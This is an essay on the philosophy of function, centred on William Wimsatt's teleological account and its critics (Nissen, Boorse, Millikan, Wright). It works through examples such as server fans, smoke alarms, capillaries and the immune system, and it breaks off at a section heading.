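He thinks the claim is false but worth acting on. An investigator who seems to have found two functions for one behaviour should check whether there are really two behaviours, two systems or two sets of conditions. That is how the capillaries came to have separate places in the hierarchy, and the result is a more detailed picture of the animal. But giving one behaviour two names just to list it under two systems would be cheating. People tell behaviours apart by what performs them, and where and when, as well as by what they are for, so there may be no honest way to divide a given behaviour.

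Loops cause a more serious problem. Wimsatt takes his example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. By pumping blood, the heart helps to maintain every part of the body, including the ribs. Sound ribs protect the organs inside them, including the heart, and so help it to go on pumping. Each contributes to the other. The argument against the uniqueness claim then runs as follows:

1. Every behaviour in a loop contributes to the next behaviour in the loop.
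2. Unless the loop is itself the top of the hierarchy, at least one behaviour in it must also contribute to something outside it.
3. That behaviour therefore contributes to two things at once, with every variable in the formula held fixed.

The second step holds because a loop has no function if it serves no purpose outside itself. Imagine two fans in an empty box, each of which only cools the other's motor. They keep each other running, but neither has a teleological function unless the pair serves a purpose beyond itself. A causal loop is not enough either. A worn fan may let its own bearings overheat, which wears it further, but no step in that process serves a purpose.

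Wimsatt rejects a defence of the uniqueness claim that relies on the time it takes to go round a loop. According to this defence, conditions have changed by the time the ribs have protected the heart, so *E* has a new value and the formula applies afresh. Wimsatt answers that conditions often have not changed in any way that matters, for instance in a body at a steady temperature in steady surroundings. Counting every moment as a new environment would also make it impossible to generalise about how animals or machines work. The defence fails outright when a behaviour has its effects inside and outside the loop at the same moment.

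Wimsatt holds that any regulating mechanism that serves a purpose should contain such loops. If the server's processor runs the program that sets the fan's speed, cooling the processor helps to keep the fan working properly and also helps to get the owner's computations done, and neither of these is a mere side effect of the other.

The problem is limited, however, because the formula can return a list of effects instead of a single one, and we can say "a function of the fan" rather than "the function". The result is no longer a neat tree, but each effect on the list must still lead, by some route, to the purpose.

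### Changing the purpose

Wimsatt keeps the purpose *P* constant within a single hierarchy, because the purpose at the top determines the functions of everything below it. A different purpose requires a different hierarchy, even for the same physical object.

If the server in the greenhouse is there to warm plants, its processor is a heater and its programs are a means of keeping the processor busy. A more efficient processor, which did the same calculations with less heat, would be worse for this purpose. The cable that carries the results out would have no function unless it also helped to warm the plants. The fan would spin as before, but everything above it in the hierarchy would be different.

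People and their bodies also give rise to more than one hierarchy. Wimsatt remarks that human purposes generally differ from evolutionary ones and often conflict with them. A contraceptive pill's function is to prevent pregnancy relative to the purposes of the woman who takes it, but that same effect is harmful relative to the purpose of leaving descendants.

Two purposes may also be different although the same words describe both. When two people play chess and each wants to win, their purposes conflict, because each wants a different player to win. Wimsatt finds it plausible that a purpose cannot conflict with itself, so the players would have different purposes. The same goes for two populations competing to survive. "Winning" and "surviving" are types of purpose, and a definite purpose must also specify which player or population is to win or survive. For some comparisons only the type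 matters, as when somebody says that the purpose of a car is to provide transport, whichever car it is.

Wimsatt also separates simple purposes from complex ones. A purpose is complex if defining its attainment requires two or more logically independent criteria, and simple otherwise. A person who seeks both advancement and pleasure has a complex purpose. Having the computations done is arguably a simple purpose, while having them done in a quiet office is a complex one, since a server can be fast and noisy or silent and slow.

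A complex purpose has its own hierarchy, but Wimsatt thinks it natural to treat that hierarchy as several simple ones joined at the top. This works well enough for describing the parts. It is true both that the fan's high speed is functional relative to fast computing and that it is harmful relative to quiet. But this does not help someone decide how fast the fan should spin, because the formula includes no way to weigh fast computing against quiet. Wimsatt considers measuring how much a part contributes to attaining a purpose, but the owner would still have to say how much each purpose matters. Many ordinary disputes about whether a feature of a machine is useful are probably about the relative importance of different purposes.

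### A goal theory or a selection theory?

Some philosophers have classified Wimsatt's account as a goal theory, others as an etiological one. Wimsatt calls it selectionist and complains that Larry Wright, whose own theory explains functions by their history, missed this when he discussed the account in 1976. According to Wimsatt, Wright also failed to see that biologists need the account's extra variables whenever they compare functions across species.

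Bigelow and Pargetter group Wimsatt with the philosopher Christopher Boorse. On their reading, both hold that a trait has a function for a creature if it helps a high enough proportion of creatures of that kind to survive. Bigelow and Pargetter propose instead that a trait has a function if it gives the creature a propensity, or standing tendency, that improves its chances of survival in its natural habitat. They object that frequency can be a poor guide to such tendencies. The warning is fair, but Wimsatt's formula doesn't refer to what usually happens. It includes the environment and, in biology, a purpose that concerns the probability of survival. In both respects it is close to their own theory, which they describe as a cousin of goal theories.

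They also think that Ernest Nagel's theory, once he had revised it to answer objections, came close to Boorse's and Wimsatt's. *On Ernest Nagel on Teleology in Biology* describes Nagel as offering a goal-contribution account, and adds that he considered it acceptable to eliminate teleological terms from biology. Wimsatt would have objected to the comparison, because he lists Nagel among those who tie functions to self-regulation, a usage he sets aside when discussing biology. The sex organs of Cummins's salmon don't contribute to the fish's self-regulation, but they help the population survive. If a "goal" is a state that a system maintains by its own behaviour, Wimsatt's theory is not a goal theory.

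*Functional Analysis and Etiology* treats Wimsatt as the leading figure in the opposing camp. The paper defends a strict rule that something a part does is its function only if doing it helps to explain causally why the part can do it now. Flight meets this condition for birds' wings because wings that helped earlier birds to fly led to more birds with wings.

The two camps disagree about particular cases. Suppose a mutation gives one animal a slightly better heart valve. Bigelow and Pargetter say the improvement has a function at once. On the strict rule it has none yet, since it has had no chance to spread. Wimsatt's account also gives the new valve a function, as soon as selection favours it, because the evolutionary usage he adopts is about what selection favours or maintains now. He does not require a history of selection, and adds only that functional things presumably owe their presence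 to selection in the great majority of cases.

Bigelow and Pargetter say that a trait that used to help but no longer does has lost its function, whereas on the etiological theory, as they describe it, the trait keeps its function. Wimsatt writes that adaptations may persist as vestigial traits after losing their original function, so he again agrees with Bigelow and Pargetter. If flying stopped being useful to Cummins's pigeons, their wings would lose the teleological function of flight but keep the perspectival one.

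Wimsatt says that most of the counterexamples to Wright's theory arise because Wright insists on a history of selection. In Wimsatt's own account, history helps investigators judge which hypotheses about function to believe. A proposed function for a complicated organ should be consistent with the organ's having been built up gradually, either for that function or for a series of others. But he denies that this history is part of what "function" means.

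Wimsatt's account can still be called selectionist because selection limits what can replace *P* in the formula. In his 1970 paper, Wimsatt asked why, if biological organisation is just an ordering of means to some end, one could not treat every interacting system as a means of maximising entropy (roughly, disorder). If "maximising entropy" could replace *P*, rust, forest fires and melting ice would all have functions. Wimsatt rules this out by holding that selection, natural or artificial, specifies the ends to which functional parts contribute.

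The two camps are therefore answering different questions about the same account. For Wimsatt, the capillaries have a function because they contribute to a purpose, and survival is a purpose because of selection. The philosopher Mihnea Capraru also combines the two ideas, but he starts with the etiological theory and adds a subordinate clause about contributing to a goal. He argues that the result covers both evolved and intended functions, and explains how an evolved function can be lost. This lends some support to the view that the two labels are not mutually exclusive.

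### Nissen's objection

The argument now depends on whether there can be purposes that nobody has, a problem Lowell Nissen spent much of his career on. In *Neutral Functional Statement Schemata* (1971), he examined nine proposed translations of function statements to see whether any function statement could be free of purpose. All but one or two failed. He took this to suggest that function statements are about causes, not probabilities or necessary conditions, and that they always refer implicitly to goals. If so, there can be functions without purposes only if there can be goals without purposes.

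Six years later Nissen addressed Wimsatt directly in *Wimsatt on Function Statements*. The works he cites include an article on purpose and teleology and a symposium on purpose and intelligent action, and his general position challenges Wimsatt's account most on the subject of purpose. In *Teleological Language In The Life Sciences*, he later argued that every existing analysis fails to explain how biologists can legitimately use teleological language. His own analysis relies on intentionality, the way thoughts and wishes are about something.

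Much of what Nissen says does not count against Wimsatt's account. Wimsatt's formula includes a term for a purpose, so he already accepts that function statements refer to one. *C* is a causal consequence, as Nissen thinks it should be. The capillary example uses probability only in describing the purpose, and a person can also aim to make something more probable.

They would also agree about the server fan. The server's owner wants some computations done, and that wish is about something, as Nissen requires. Given the wish, physics and the machine's layout determine what the fan contributes, though the owner may never have heard of the fan, so a mind is needed only at the top of the hierarchy.

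Capillaries have no owner, and Wimsatt treats survival as the ultimate purpose because selection promotes it. Someone who shares Nissen's view will answer that selection merely has results, and that calling one of them a purpose uses a word from human life without the wishes that gave it meaning. The formula cannot settle this, because it works equally well for any *P*, as the case of entropy shows. But Nissen's view has an awkward consequence too. If functions depend on goals and goals depend on thoughts or wishes, then either somebody intended capillaries to regulate heat, or physiologists are speaking figuratively when they say what capillaries are for.

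Even if Nissen is right, the formula still holds as an account of what follows once there is a purpose. A person could accept everything Wimsatt says about how capillaries promote survival and still deny that survival is a purpose.

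## Evaluative functions: working properly, and how that differs from reaching a goal

Wimsatt's formula assigns the same function to every cooling fan of a given model in a given kind of server, even if one runs quietly for ten years and another seizes up every warm afternoon. Someone who says the second fan isn't functioning properly agrees that it is there to carry heat away, but thinks it does so badly.

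This complaint uses the evaluative notion of function. A thing functions in this sense if it does what it is supposed to do, well enough, in the conditions in which it is supposed to do it. If it fails in those conditions, it malfunctions. Calling the notion evaluative doesn't imply that anybody approves of the result, since a landmine that explodes under a farmer's foot is also working properly.

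Futility Closet's *Function Statements* (2014) describes a sewing machine designed with a self-destruct button. Pressing the button will never do any good or further anyone's goals, but its function still seems to be to destroy the machine. The button would be faulty if pressing it left the machine working.

### Having a function and functioning well

A broken hair dryer is still for drying hair. Hennig, in *Constituent Functions*, adds that his hair dryer would have this function even if it had always been broken. It would be no use to him, but it would still be a hair dryer that doesn't work, unlike a lump of plastic, which has no function to perform.

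Hennig therefore separates a thing's function from its functioning. One dryer may function better than another, but neither has its function to a greater degree. We judge how well a dryer works by comparing it with a prototype, a flawless dryer that may exist only in the imagination, and the result is always some fraction of perfect working. This fraction is usually rough, since nobody can tell 50 percent from 51 percent unless the dryer's performance has measurable effects. We must also say what kind of thing we are judging it as, since Hennig's dryer is bad at drying hair but works much better as a paperweight.

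The history of the word suggests the same distinction. Krohs (2023) explains in *Function* that *functio* meant the exercise of a public office in the Middle Ages. A mayor who neglects the town is a bad mayor, but she is still the mayor, so people can blame her for the neglect. Krohs makes the same point about anything with a function. If it lost its function by failing to perform it, the norm would no longer apply.

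Cummins accepts that consequence for broken hearts, but some who share his general approach do not. According to *Rethinking Biological Functions*, Brandon Conley has proposed that a part malfunctions when it fails to play the role that similar parts play in similar systems. A leaky heart can then keep its function, though somebody has to decide which hearts are similar enough to compare it with.

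A failure also has to originate in the thing itself to count as a malfunction. Millikan (2021), in *Biofunctions*, lists some of the conditions for which people design a washing machine. It stands upright on a fairly level floor, in air at about one atmosphere, with hot and cold water and electricity at about 110 volts. The clothes have a reasonable amount of ordinary dirt on them and are not soaked in wet tar. A machine that leaves tar on a shirt or stops in a power cut is not faulty. Such lists are never complete. In his late essay, Wimsatt recalls that his 1972 paper discussed "other things being equal" clauses, and holds that functional assessments cannot do without them.

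Sometimes the conditions a tool needs in order to work disappear for good. *An evolutionary approach to Function* (2013) raises the question of whether a spanner sized in inches loses its function when a country goes metric. It might on Wimsatt's formula, because the environment is one of the variables, and a spanner with no nuts left to turn contributes to nothing. Yet a mechanic could still tell a sound inch spanner from one with worn jaws, so the standard for judging the spanner would still apply after it had stopped being useful.

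### Where the standard comes from

People judge whether something is working by its design, by the history of its type, by what is normal for things of its kind, or by what its users need. These standards often but not always agree.

The obvious standard for whether a machine works properly is its design. Millikan points out that the circuit diagram supplied with a washing machine shows how its makers intended it to work, which may not be how it actually works. Wimsatt notes that designers explicitly allow for some variation, some rate of failure and a limited life. A light bulb rated for a thousand hours that fails after eleven hundred has therefore worked properly.

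This standard has trouble with bad designs. Suppose a company designs a smoke alarm that responds to flames but not to smouldering furniture, and every alarm it sells behaves this way. None of them is faulty by the specification, even if people die in smouldering houses. Organisms raise a different problem because they have no specification.

Many philosophers follow the etiological account and judge organs by their ancestry. Krohs credits Karen Neander with a clear version of this idea, in which the relevant history is that of the type, not of the individual heart, so the standard for hearts applies even to one that has never pumped anything. Millikan's theory also relies on history and explicitly allows for malformed items. On her view, a deaf ear still has the function of enabling hearing, and a mispronounced word may keep the function of the word the speaker was copying.

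Millikan coined the term "proper functions" for such functions, using "proper" in the sense of the Latin *proprius*, "one's own". A thing's proper function is the job that belongs to it because of its lineage. In ordinary English, "functioning properly" means working well, and Millikan notes that "proper" tends to be evaluative in that phrase. A deaf ear still has its proper function even though it does not function properly. Millikan does call proper functions normative, but by a norm she means any measure that things can depart from, including a numerical average. People who say it ought to be sunny tomorrow rely on a norm of this kind, and they would not consider rain a fault in the weather.

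Boorse (1977), in *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, looks for a standard in statistics instead. He compares an organism with a reference class, an age group of one sex of a species, such as girls aged seven to nine. A part's normal function is the contribution it typically makes, within that class, to the individual's survival and reproduction. The part functions normally if its efficiency in doing so is within or above some central range for the class.

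Boorse includes "or above" because a long-distance runner's unusually good heart is not diseased. He uses "efficiency" to mean how well a process serves survival and reproduction, not how much of the process there is. An overactive thyroid is not functioning especially well, because secreting too much hormone does as much damage as secreting too little.

The definition handles some odd cases well. The function of the lens in the eye is to focus light even though some people have cataracts, because the great majority of lenses do so. And if one squirrel catches its tail in a crack and so avoids being hit by a car, protection from cars does not become a function of squirrels' tails. Boorse concedes that the lower limit of the normal range is a matter of convention, but thinks this seldom matters because most diseases cause deficits that are unusual by any reasonable standard. In a 1987 passage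 that Boorse (2024) reprints, he also describes a human being with nothing pathological at any level as ideal and nonexistent.

The main objection is that faults can be common. Tooth decay is statistically normal, but dentists still treat it as a disease. Boorse regards tooth decay as one of a few exceptions. Hausman (2014) discusses a broader criticism by Schwartz, who argues that the frequency of a condition seems irrelevant to whether it is pathological. This criticism looks decisive for machines. When a carmaker recalls every car of one model because the brakes fail, the failing brakes are statistically normal for that model but still faulty.

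Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, argues against Boorse's claim that empirical facts alone determine who is healthy. One objection to this claim is that the facts don't determine which reference class to use. For example, stiff arteries may be typical of men of eighty but very untypical of men in general, and a doctor can't decide from those two facts alone which group to compare a patient with.

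Users' needs are the least reliable of the four standards. An ordinary smoke alarm is useless to a deaf tenant. She can reasonably demand one that flashes or shakes the bed, but she would be wrong to report the old one as broken when it merely doesn't suit her. Needs do seem to matter in the case of the car brakes, though. Even if the factory made the brakes exactly as the engineers drew them, people will call them defective because drivers need to stop.

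None of these standards is right for every case, so "the alarm is working" is incomplete until it is clear whether the speaker means that it meets its specification, does what other alarms do, or does what the household needs.

### One smoke alarm, four fires

Suppose the specification requires a smoke alarm to sound loudly within a minute of a certain amount of smoke reaching it. The family who bought it did so in order to get out alive if the house caught fire. That goal is theirs and not the alarm's, since the alarm would go on making the same noise if they slept through it. There are four ways in which a fire could turn out:

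| | The family escapes | The family does not escape |
|---|---|---|
| **The alarm works** | It sounds, and they wake up and walk out. | It sounds, but the fire has already cut off the only staircase. |
| **The alarm is broken** | It stays silent, but a neighbour sees the flames and hammers on the door. | It stays silent, and nobody wakes in time. |

A thing can work properly without anyone reaching the goal it is there to serve, and people can reach that goal even if the thing fails. In the fire on the staircase, the alarm worked but the family died. In the second fire, the alarm failed but the neighbour rescued the family. An inspector who examines the alarm afterwards should pass it after the first fire and fail it after the second.

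Even when the alarm works and the family escapes, the alarm may not have saved them. Perhaps they were already up with a crying baby and had smelled the smoke. A family that died with a broken alarm might have died even if the alarm had worked, because the stairs were on fire. To find out whether the alarm made a difference, we have to ask what would have happened otherwise.

A working smoke alarm can fail to reach its goal because the goals people care about depend on things besides the alarm. If the goal were only to make a loud noise whenever there is smoke, a working alarm would always attain it. But people buy alarms to help their families escape fires, and for that the noise has to wake the family and they have to find a way out.

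The caterpillar of the goldtail moth is a similar case among living things. In spring it moves towards light, which normally brings it to the top of a plant, where the new leaves are. Wimsatt describes an experiment with a T-shaped maze that has a light at one end and leaves at the other. The caterpillar heads for the light and away from its food. Wimsatt presents this as a way of making an adaptation fail, and he says elsewhere that suitable circumstances can make any adaptation malfunction. That is a broad use of "malfunction". The caterpillar would find food on an ordinary plant, so it seems better to say that its mechanism is sound but in the wrong place.

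The same can happen outside a laboratory. Wimsatt observes in the Evolution and Cognition article that animals preparing for a change of season commonly respond to day length, which is easier to detect than the coming change in temperature or food and usually predicts it. If a hare turns white in a winter without snow, its response to the shortening days has worked properly, but a fox can easily see it.

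Boorse's example is Lucrezia Borgia, who supposedly took gradually increasing doses of arsenic until she could share a poisoned dinner with her enemies. By the end of the meal she was healthier than any of her guests. But in Boorse's view her tolerance had not in itself made her any healthier, and her guests' bodies may have been working perfectly before the meal.

### How the purpose sets the standard

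In any single fire, a smoke alarm can work properly without the goal being reached, or fail when the goal is reached anyway, but what counts as working properly still depends on the alarm's purpose. Inspectors test how loud an alarm is and ignore its colour because it has to wake people who are asleep. In a warehouse that is empty at night, the owner would care less about the noise and more about whether the alarm sent a signal to the fire station.

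The purpose also affects how strict the standard should be. A very sensitive smoke alarm will go off when somebody burns toast, and a less sensitive one may miss the start of a fire. Because missing a fire is far worse than a false alarm, designers should accept a fair number of false alarms, but not so many that people remove the battery. An alarm that sounds at burnt toast is therefore probably working properly, but one that sounds in clean air is not.

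The self-destruct button has a standard of working, and it presumably serves a purpose even though it does nobody any good, since its designer would have wanted a machine that blows up when somebody presses the button. Wimsatt's formula doesn't require the purpose to be sensible, so the button need not be an exception.

In the functional hierarchy, purposes determine what the parts should do. Parts that do it normally improve the chances of attaining the purpose, but they do not guarantee it. Wimsatt applies this to adaptations as well, writing that even in an organism's normal environment, an adaptation that performs properly does not guarantee that the organism will survive or produce viable offspring.

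### Measuring a part's contribution

Some parts improve the chances much more than others. Wimsatt contrasts the normal operation of the heart with the normal growth of a fingernail: both are functional, but it would be strange to give them the same status. In an endnote to the Evolution and Cognition article he describes an obvious way to measure the difference, which he calls the degree of functionality:

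*degree of functionality* = (probability of attaining the purpose with the part) − (probability of attaining it without the part)

The result ranges from −1 to +1. It is +1 if the purpose is certain to be achieved with the part and impossible to achieve without it, and −1 if the reverse is true. A part that makes no difference scores 0. Positive, zero and negative scores correspond to Wimsatt's functional, nonfunctional and disfunctional effects. For a behaviour, the same calculation compares what happens when it occurs with what happens when it does not.

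Here is the calculation, with invented probabilities, for one smoke alarm in perfect working order in three buildings. The purpose is that everyone survives a fire.

| Building | Survival with the alarm | Survival without it | Degree of functionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| House with clear exits | 0.95 | 0.70 | +0.25 |
| House whose only staircase soon fills with smoke | 0.35 | 0.30 | +0.05 |
| Block of fireproof flats with a smoky stairwell | 0.90 | 0.96 | −0.06 |

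In the house with clear exits, the alarm gives people time to leave. In the house with one staircase, people wake up sooner but usually still can't get out. In the block of flats, people would be safer staying in their flats, but the alarm sends them out into the smoke. By Wimsatt's measure the alarm is disfunctional there, though it is doing what its makers designed it to do.

The measure shows how much a part contributes to a purpose in a particular environment, so it refines the teleological notion. Whether the part works properly has to be measured separately, for example by the proportion of tests with real smoke in which the alarm sounds. The alarm in the flats could pass 100 out of 100 such tests and still score −0.06 for its contribution to the purpose.

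A broken part also differs from an absent one. A family that trusts a broken alarm may not buy another. If its chance of surviving is then 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a family that knows it has no alarm, the broken alarm scores −0.02.

### Wimsatt's doubts about the measure

Wimsatt thought this measure faced many problems, one of which is deciding what "without the part" means. Without its alarm, the house might have a bare patch of ceiling, a different alarm, or a nervous owner who sleeps lightly. Each possibility gives a different probability of survival and so a different score for the same alarm. Wimsatt says a thought experiment in which only the part changes is ambiguous unless someone specifies it in great detail. Ideally one would know the probability of attaining the purpose for every possible state of the system, and even then there would be several ways to define the measure.

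Wimsatt also thought it would be convenient if a system's degree of functionality were the sum of the degrees of its immediate parts. Simple cases show why this is hard to achieve. Suppose the house with clear exits has two identical alarms in the same hallway, and either would wake everyone. Removing one changes nothing, so each scores 0, but removing both lowers the chance of survival from 0.95 to 0.70. The pair therefore scores +0.25, although the individual scores sum to 0. Parts that depend on each other cause the opposite problem. If the house has only one alarm, removing either its battery or its siren silences it, so each part scores +0.25, and together they score twice as much as the whole alarm. Wimsatt wanted definitions that would make the scores add up in real systems, rather than a rule simply stipulating that they do.

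He says biologists can sometimes use selection coefficients, which express how strongly selection favours or opposes a trait, but that far more often no such simple standard is available. He wants the measure only so that he can say two systems with the same layout are not very similar if a part that is vital in one is nearly irrelevant in the other, and rough scores are enough for that.

### Why removing a part can mislead

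A more direct way to find the score would be to remove the part and see what happens. Wimsatt objects that removing a part usually does more than remove its contribution. It also stops any useless or harmful effects the part may have had on its neighbours, and the operation itself may cause damage unrelated to what the part was doing.

In R. L. Gregory's example, a careless investigator who removed an engine's spark plugs might take them for "sputter suppressors". Gregory makes the same point about a radio in a recording for Web of Stories. If somebody takes out a component and the radio begins to howl, that does not mean the component was there to suppress howling. He says the remaining parts form a different system, and each works differently because its surroundings have changed. He thinks many neurologists make this mistake when a patient who has lost part of the brain develops a new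 symptom.

We could make the same error with a linked set of smoke alarms. Suppose that removing the attic alarm makes the control panel in the hall beep all night. In a way, the attic alarm kept the panel quiet, but nobody installed it for that purpose.

Wimsatt describes several ways in which removal can mislead:

- The change that an experimenter notices may be the most obvious one and not the most important.
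- The part may help with something that the organism protects so well, by other means, that its loss does not show under the conditions of the test.
- Other parts may share the work, but because they stay in place throughout the experiment, nobody thinks to credit them.

People often make the last error when they speak of "the gene for" a trait. Wimsatt contrasts them with the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan, who was careful to insist in 1916 that calling a character the product of a particular factor means only that it is the factor's most conspicuous effect.

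Even a perfect measurement of the degree of functionality would not prevent these mistakes. A spark plug would rightly score highly relative to the purpose of completing a journey. But the score measures how much the plug matters, not what it does, so an investigator who believed the plug was a sputter suppressor could accept the score without changing their mind.

Studying faults is still useful. Wimsatt says that studying how a system behaves when things go wrong is a very powerful way to find out how it is organised, provided that investigators consider harmful and neutral interactions as well as useful ones. Krohs says that malfunctions often make it possible to discover functions in the first place. A person may never think about what the small bones of the ear do until they stiffen and sound fades. The fading is good evidence that the bones help with hearing, but finding out that they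 pass on vibrations requires studying how they move.

### When the body harms itself

Cases are hardest when part of a body damages the rest. Two of Wimsatt's examples look alike, but only one is a malfunction.

In autoimmune disease, the immune system becomes sensitive to the body's own proteins and attacks them as if they were foreign. Wimsatt classes this as a disfunctional interaction with the body's other systems. Relative to survival, the attack has a negative degree of functionality, although having an immune system has a large positive one.

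It is less obvious what exactly has malfunctioned. An immune cell that destroys healthy tissue may find and kill its target as efficiently as it would a virus-infected cell. If its job is to destroy whatever the immune system has marked as foreign, it is working properly. The failure came earlier, when the system treated the body's own protein as foreign. Similarly, if the smoke alarm's sensor signals smoke in clean air, the siren that then sounds is working properly. Each behaviour has to be judged separately, by its own standard. But the immune system as a whole is supposed to protect the body, and by that standard it is malfunctioning. Like Boorse's overactive thyroid, it is doing too much of something that is useful only in the right amount and the right place, so it would be a mistake to say that it is functioning too well.

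The other example is extreme cold. When a mammal can no longer keep its whole body warm, circulation to the extremities drops sharply, so the limbs get colder and the vital organs stay warm for longer. As Wimsatt remarks, people are more likely to survive frozen hands and feet than a frozen brain. Producing enough heat for the whole body would be better still, but any physical system has limits. Someone who looked only at the fingers, though, would see a circulatory system failing to deliver blood.

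*Rethinking Biological Functions*, by Dong and Piccinini, defines malfunction in a way that gives the right answer here. A mechanism malfunctions if it fails to perform its function at an appropriate rate in an appropriate situation. Digestion slows during hard exercise because the muscles need the blood, and Dong and Piccinini count this as a trade-off, not a malfunction. Very little blood may likewise be the appropriate amount for fingers in a blizzard. Frostbite can leave those fingers unable to perform their function afterwards, so a system that is working properly can cause a malfunction elsewhere.

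What counts as "appropriate" in that definition depends on the purpose. Cutting off the fingers is appropriate in a blizzard because it makes survival more likely. It would not be appropriate if the purpose were to play the piano again, and some pianists might accept a lower chance of survival to keep their fingers. Even when the purpose is fixed, it can be hard to tell what is appropriate. Wimsatt says that whether something locally harmful is good for the whole is among the most difficult issues to resolve in complex systems.

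Sometimes the situation alone makes the difference. In people with Raynaud's phenomenon, the small blood vessels of the fingers clamp shut in mild cold, such as when they reach into a refrigerator. The vessels are doing much the same thing as in the blizzard, but the rest of the body is in no danger, so the fingers go white and numb without any benefit.

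## Purpose without a conscious mind

Blood vessels in cold fingers narrow without anyone deciding that they should. If this narrowing serves a purpose, there are purposes that no conscious mind has. Wimsatt accepts this in the Evolution and Cognition article, where he treats purpose as a theoretical construct that doesn't require a conscious agent.

### The argument

Wimsatt does not number his premises, but his reasoning comes to this:

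1. Something has a purpose, in the broad sense, if it has certain logical features of human purposes, above all an ordering of means and ends.
2. Selection produces those features.
3. Selection can happen without a conscious mind.
4. So there can be purposes without a conscious mind.

The third premise is the easiest to accept. When an antibiotic kills most of the bacteria in a dish and the resistant ones multiply, nobody has to choose the survivors. The first premise is partly a proposal about how to use a word, and Wimsatt's critics mostly criticize it on that point. The second premise needs explaining because selection works differently in evolution, learning and planning.

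If thick fur helps foxes survive an Arctic winter, natural selection also favours whatever makes fur grow thick. Wimsatt says the purpose here is, roughly, whatever selection maximises on balance for a given evolutionary unit. Foxes don't have to want this for it to be the purpose, and biologists have to work out what it is.

In trial-and-error learning, a hungry cat shut in a latched box scratches, bites and pushes until one push happens to open the latch and the cat gets out to food. After enough trials, it stops biting and goes straight to the latch. It keeps pushing because pushing opens the latch, and it keeps walking to the latch because that lets it push. The cat may well be conscious, but this explanation of why pushing replaced biting does not mention consciousness.

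In planning, the variants are thoughts. A traveller who has to catch a flight imagines taking the bus, the train or a taxi, and rejects whatever would get her there late. If she chooses the train, she needs a ticket, and to buy the ticket she needs her purse. Designers do the same when they compare several sketches before building.

Wimsatt expects his analysis to cover deliberate human action, learning and problem-solving, and the parts of social science in which cultural evolution matters. The psychologist Donald Campbell had already been applying a model of natural selection to psychology and the theory of knowledge since 1956, and Wimsatt cited him in the 1970 paper.

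However, selection lacks some features of human purposes. The traveller has an end in mind before she compares the means, whereas in evolution nothing represents survival in advance. People can also aim at things that never happen. Inventors have spent years trying to build perpetual-motion machines, but natural selection can only favour an effect that some variant has. This is consistent with Wimsatt's claim, which is only that *certain* features are shared.

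### Rust, rivers and spreading chemicals

If purposes need so little, we may find them in things to which nobody wants to ascribe them. This worry is behind Wimsatt's 1970 questions about entropy and spreading chemicals. He raised them at a symposium where others had tried to explain biological order by "dissipative structures", patterns that last only while energy flows through them, such as a candle flame. He thought this explanation left out adaptation, but admitted that his own appeal to adaptation and selection was open to a similar objection.

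Wimsatt's requirement that selection specify the end answers the question about entropy in most cases. Total entropy rises when an iron gate rusts, but none of the gate's parts are there because they raised entropy more than alternative parts did. Entropy would have risen whichever parts the gate had. An end can explain why certain means are present only if other means were possible and were not selected because they served it less well.

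However, some physical processes involve selection, loosely defined. When a river splits on a plain, the channel with the most water may scour its bed deeper and so draw off more water, while the others silt up. Some channels last and others disappear because of what they do, yet it would be odd to say that the river's purpose is to have one deep channel.

The question about chemicals also has easy and hard cases. When vinegar reacts with baking soda, sodium acetate builds up because the ingredients keep reacting. The sodium acetate already in the bowl doesn't help produce more, so nothing there resembles selection. The case is harder when two kinds of molecule each catalyse their own production from the same raw material, because the faster kind may then displace the slower one because of what it does.

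Wimsatt imagined molecules of this sort built from two units each, and remarked that they could show the ratios Mendel found in peas. If units A and B are equally common and pair at random, a quarter of the molecules will be AA, half AB and a quarter BB. He said that most mathematical theories in biology apply unchanged to such simple systems, and often much more accurately than to organisms.

Wimsatt took this as a sign that the theories leave out the phenotype, which he saw as what is distinctive about organisms. The phenotype is the body and behaviour that develop from the genes and deal with the surroundings. He criticised George Williams for describing natural selection as if it concerned only genes and average fitness, with nothing in between. This reminded him of Samuel Butler's remark that a hen is just an egg's way of making another egg. For Wimsatt, "the means are as definitive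 of life as the ends." He quoted the biologist C. H. Waddington, who would not have called a system alive merely because it passed on information that could mutate.

This answers the hard version well. A hen's gizzard grinds grain, which helps feed the muscles that let her escape from foxes. The winning molecule makes more of itself, but it has no parts that are there because they help it do so. The deep river channel has no such parts either. In both cases selection has sorted the variants without building a functional hierarchy.

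Wimsatt was describing biological organisation, not saying where purposes begin, and his account does not draw a sharp line. If a molecule acquired a side group that sped up its copying, and spread for that reason, it would have a chain of two steps. Anyone who accepts his notion of purpose should probably accept borderline cases.

Bedau (1991), in *Can Biological Teleology Be Naturalized?*, raised a similar difficulty with crystals. As Nguyen describes the case in *A Functional Naturalism*, a population of crystals undergoes natural selection in a world without life, where nothing has a function. Nguyen finds this a powerful objection to the view that selection is enough for function. He adds that one could reply that only parts of living things have biological functions. That reply depends on how life is defined, and Nguyen notes that Bedau himself later defended a view on which crystals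 count as alive. Given Wimsatt's stress on means, one could instead ask whether the crystals have features that selection kept because they help other features to do something.

### How much history?

Wimsatt requires only that selection favour or maintain a trait now, but Larry Wright and Ruth Millikan define function partly by a thing's history.

Wright proposed his formula in 1973. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, quote the version from his 1976 book, on which "the function of *X* is *Z*" means two things:

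- *X* is there because it does *Z*.
- *Z* is a consequence of *X*'s being there.

The formula refers to neither minds nor natural selection, so it covers both a heart and a stone someone has put down to hold a door open. But it also covers effects that are not functions. In Boorse's well-known counterexample, gas escapes from a broken hose in a laboratory and knocks out the scientist before he can repair it. The break is still there because it releases gas, and the gas escapes because the break is there, but releasing gas is not the break's function.

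Millikan's theory excludes the hose because the break is not a copy of earlier breaks that did the same thing. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) gives a rough version of her definition, with two ways for an item to have *F* as its proper function. In the first, the item is a copy of earlier items that did *F* partly because of the copied properties, and it exists because they did *F*. A heart qualifies this way. In the second, the item is the product of a device that has *F* as its own proper function and normally achieves *F* by producing such items. This covers new things, such as a pattern that no chameleon has had before, produced by a mechanism whose function is to match the animal to its background.

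Millikan also argues that conscious purposes and intentions have proper functions that coincide with their contents. An intention to open a window, for instance, has the function of getting the window open. On Millikan's theory, a person's intention and a kidney both get their purposes from the right kind of history. This differs from the common view that purpose belongs primarily to minds and that talk of a kidney's purpose is borrowed from there.

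Several critics of such theories have pointed out that William Harvey discovered the heart's function without knowing about natural selection. Millikan replies that she is not describing what people have in mind when they use the word "function". Her definition is like the statement that water is H₂O, which is true of the water people drank before anyone knew chemistry.

### The accidental duplicate

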